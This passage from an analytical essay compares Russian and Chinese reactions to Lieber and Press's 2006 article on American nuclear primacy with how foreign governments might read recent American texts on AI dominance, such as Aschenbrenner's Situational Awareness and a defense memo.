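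It is unclear how much of this was a response to Lieber and Press. Russian experts told the newspaper that the American withdrawal from the treaty had made Moscow determined to deploy missiles that could get past any shield. The first regiment of mobile Topol-M missiles was due to enter service that year, and the Bulava submarine missile was due by 2008. Russia had begun work on both well before the article came out. At most, the article could have affected how fast and how publicly the government pursued plans it already had.

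Some Russians had their own reasons to use the alarm. Arbatov had told the embassy that an American attempt at intimidation would lead Russia to invest more in its arsenal. A few weeks later he called for Russia to build about 30 Topol-M missiles a year instead of eight, which he described as modernisation rather than an arms race. He may have been sincere both times, but an expert who wants more missiles has reason to take an article about Russian weakness seriously, much as Chinese officers seeking money for military AI had reason to stress American progress.

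### A calmer reaction in China

Lieber and Press thought China was even more vulnerable than Russia. They counted only 18 Chinese missiles at fixed sites that could reach the United States. China kept the warheads in storage and the missiles unfuelled, and fuelling them would take about two hours. They believed the United States could already disarm China, even if Chinese forces were on alert.

At least one commentary in a prominent Chinese newspaper dismissed the claim. On 29 March 2006, *People's Daily* published an article by the scholar Shen Dingli under a title that called "absolute nuclear hegemony" a fantasy.

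Blair and Chen offer a longer explanation of why Chinese strategists might not worry. China had promised never to use nuclear weapons first and planned to retaliate only after absorbing an attack. Its leaders believed that a small arsenal was enough to prevent blackmail and that a stronger power could not gain political advantage from extra warheads. Mao Zedong thought China was too large for anyone to conquer, with or without nuclear weapons. Even after the United States had considered nuclear attacks on China in 1953, 1954–55 and 1964, China kept its arsenal small and did not try to catch up.

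Blair and Chen found that Chinese strategists were more concerned about conventional weapons. American conventional precision missiles might destroy China's small nuclear force without breaking the taboo on using nuclear weapons, and missile defence wouldn't break it either. Blair and Chen thought this was putting some pressure on the strategists to abandon China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

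Blair and Chen describe Chinese doctrine more than reactions to the article, and a weaker state has good reason to insist that superiority is useless. They also acknowledge that China could not have afforded an arms race with either superpower. China's nuclear arsenal has grown considerably since 2006, so its indifference to numbers either did not last or was never as complete as Blair and Chen believed.

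### How far the case applies to AI

The 2006 reaction does not show how Russian officials have read the AI Action Plan, the Genesis Mission or the essays of American company heads, which only Russian statements and actions about those texts can establish. But the American texts can be compared, and some of the differences would matter as much to a reader in Moscow as to one in Beijing.

Lieber and Press wrote about weapons already in service. Podvig and Dvorkin could dispute the details immediately, and Russia could respond by sending more submarines to sea and dispersing its mobile missiles in a crisis. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is mostly about systems that did not yet exist when he wrote it. An expert can argue that his forecast is unlikely but can't refute it by counting existing systems, and it would be much harder for a government that believed him to decide how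 to respond. Claims about a finished model such as Claude Mythos are closer to the nuclear case, because they concern a system that already exists.

Aschenbrenner's argument and the 2006 dispute both involve whether sensors can find submarines and mobile missiles. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find them. Lieber and Press assumed that American sensors could already find the few Russian missiles in the field, an assumption Blair and Chen called "a very weak reed". A planner who had agreed with Blair and Chen in 2006 would have to ask whether AI might eventually make the assumption correct. The planner could take that question seriously without believing that Aschenbrenner spoke for anyone in Washington.

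Arbatov's contacts paid attention to Lieber and Press, two little-known professors, because of the journal that published them, whereas Dario Amodei and Aschenbrenner owe much of their audience to their work at frontier labs. Unlike Aschenbrenner, Lieber and Press also said outright that Washington was already seeking primacy. These differences may not matter to a suspicious reader. The Russians who saw a hidden sponsor behind the 2006 article seem to have been guided more by their existing suspicions of Washington than by what Lieber and Press could have known.

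American diplomats would find some AI statements harder to disown than the 2006 article. Burns could truthfully tell the Kremlin that Lieber and Press did not speak for the United States. An ambassador could give the same answer about an essay by Amodei, but not about the defense secretary's memo on "Military AI Dominance".
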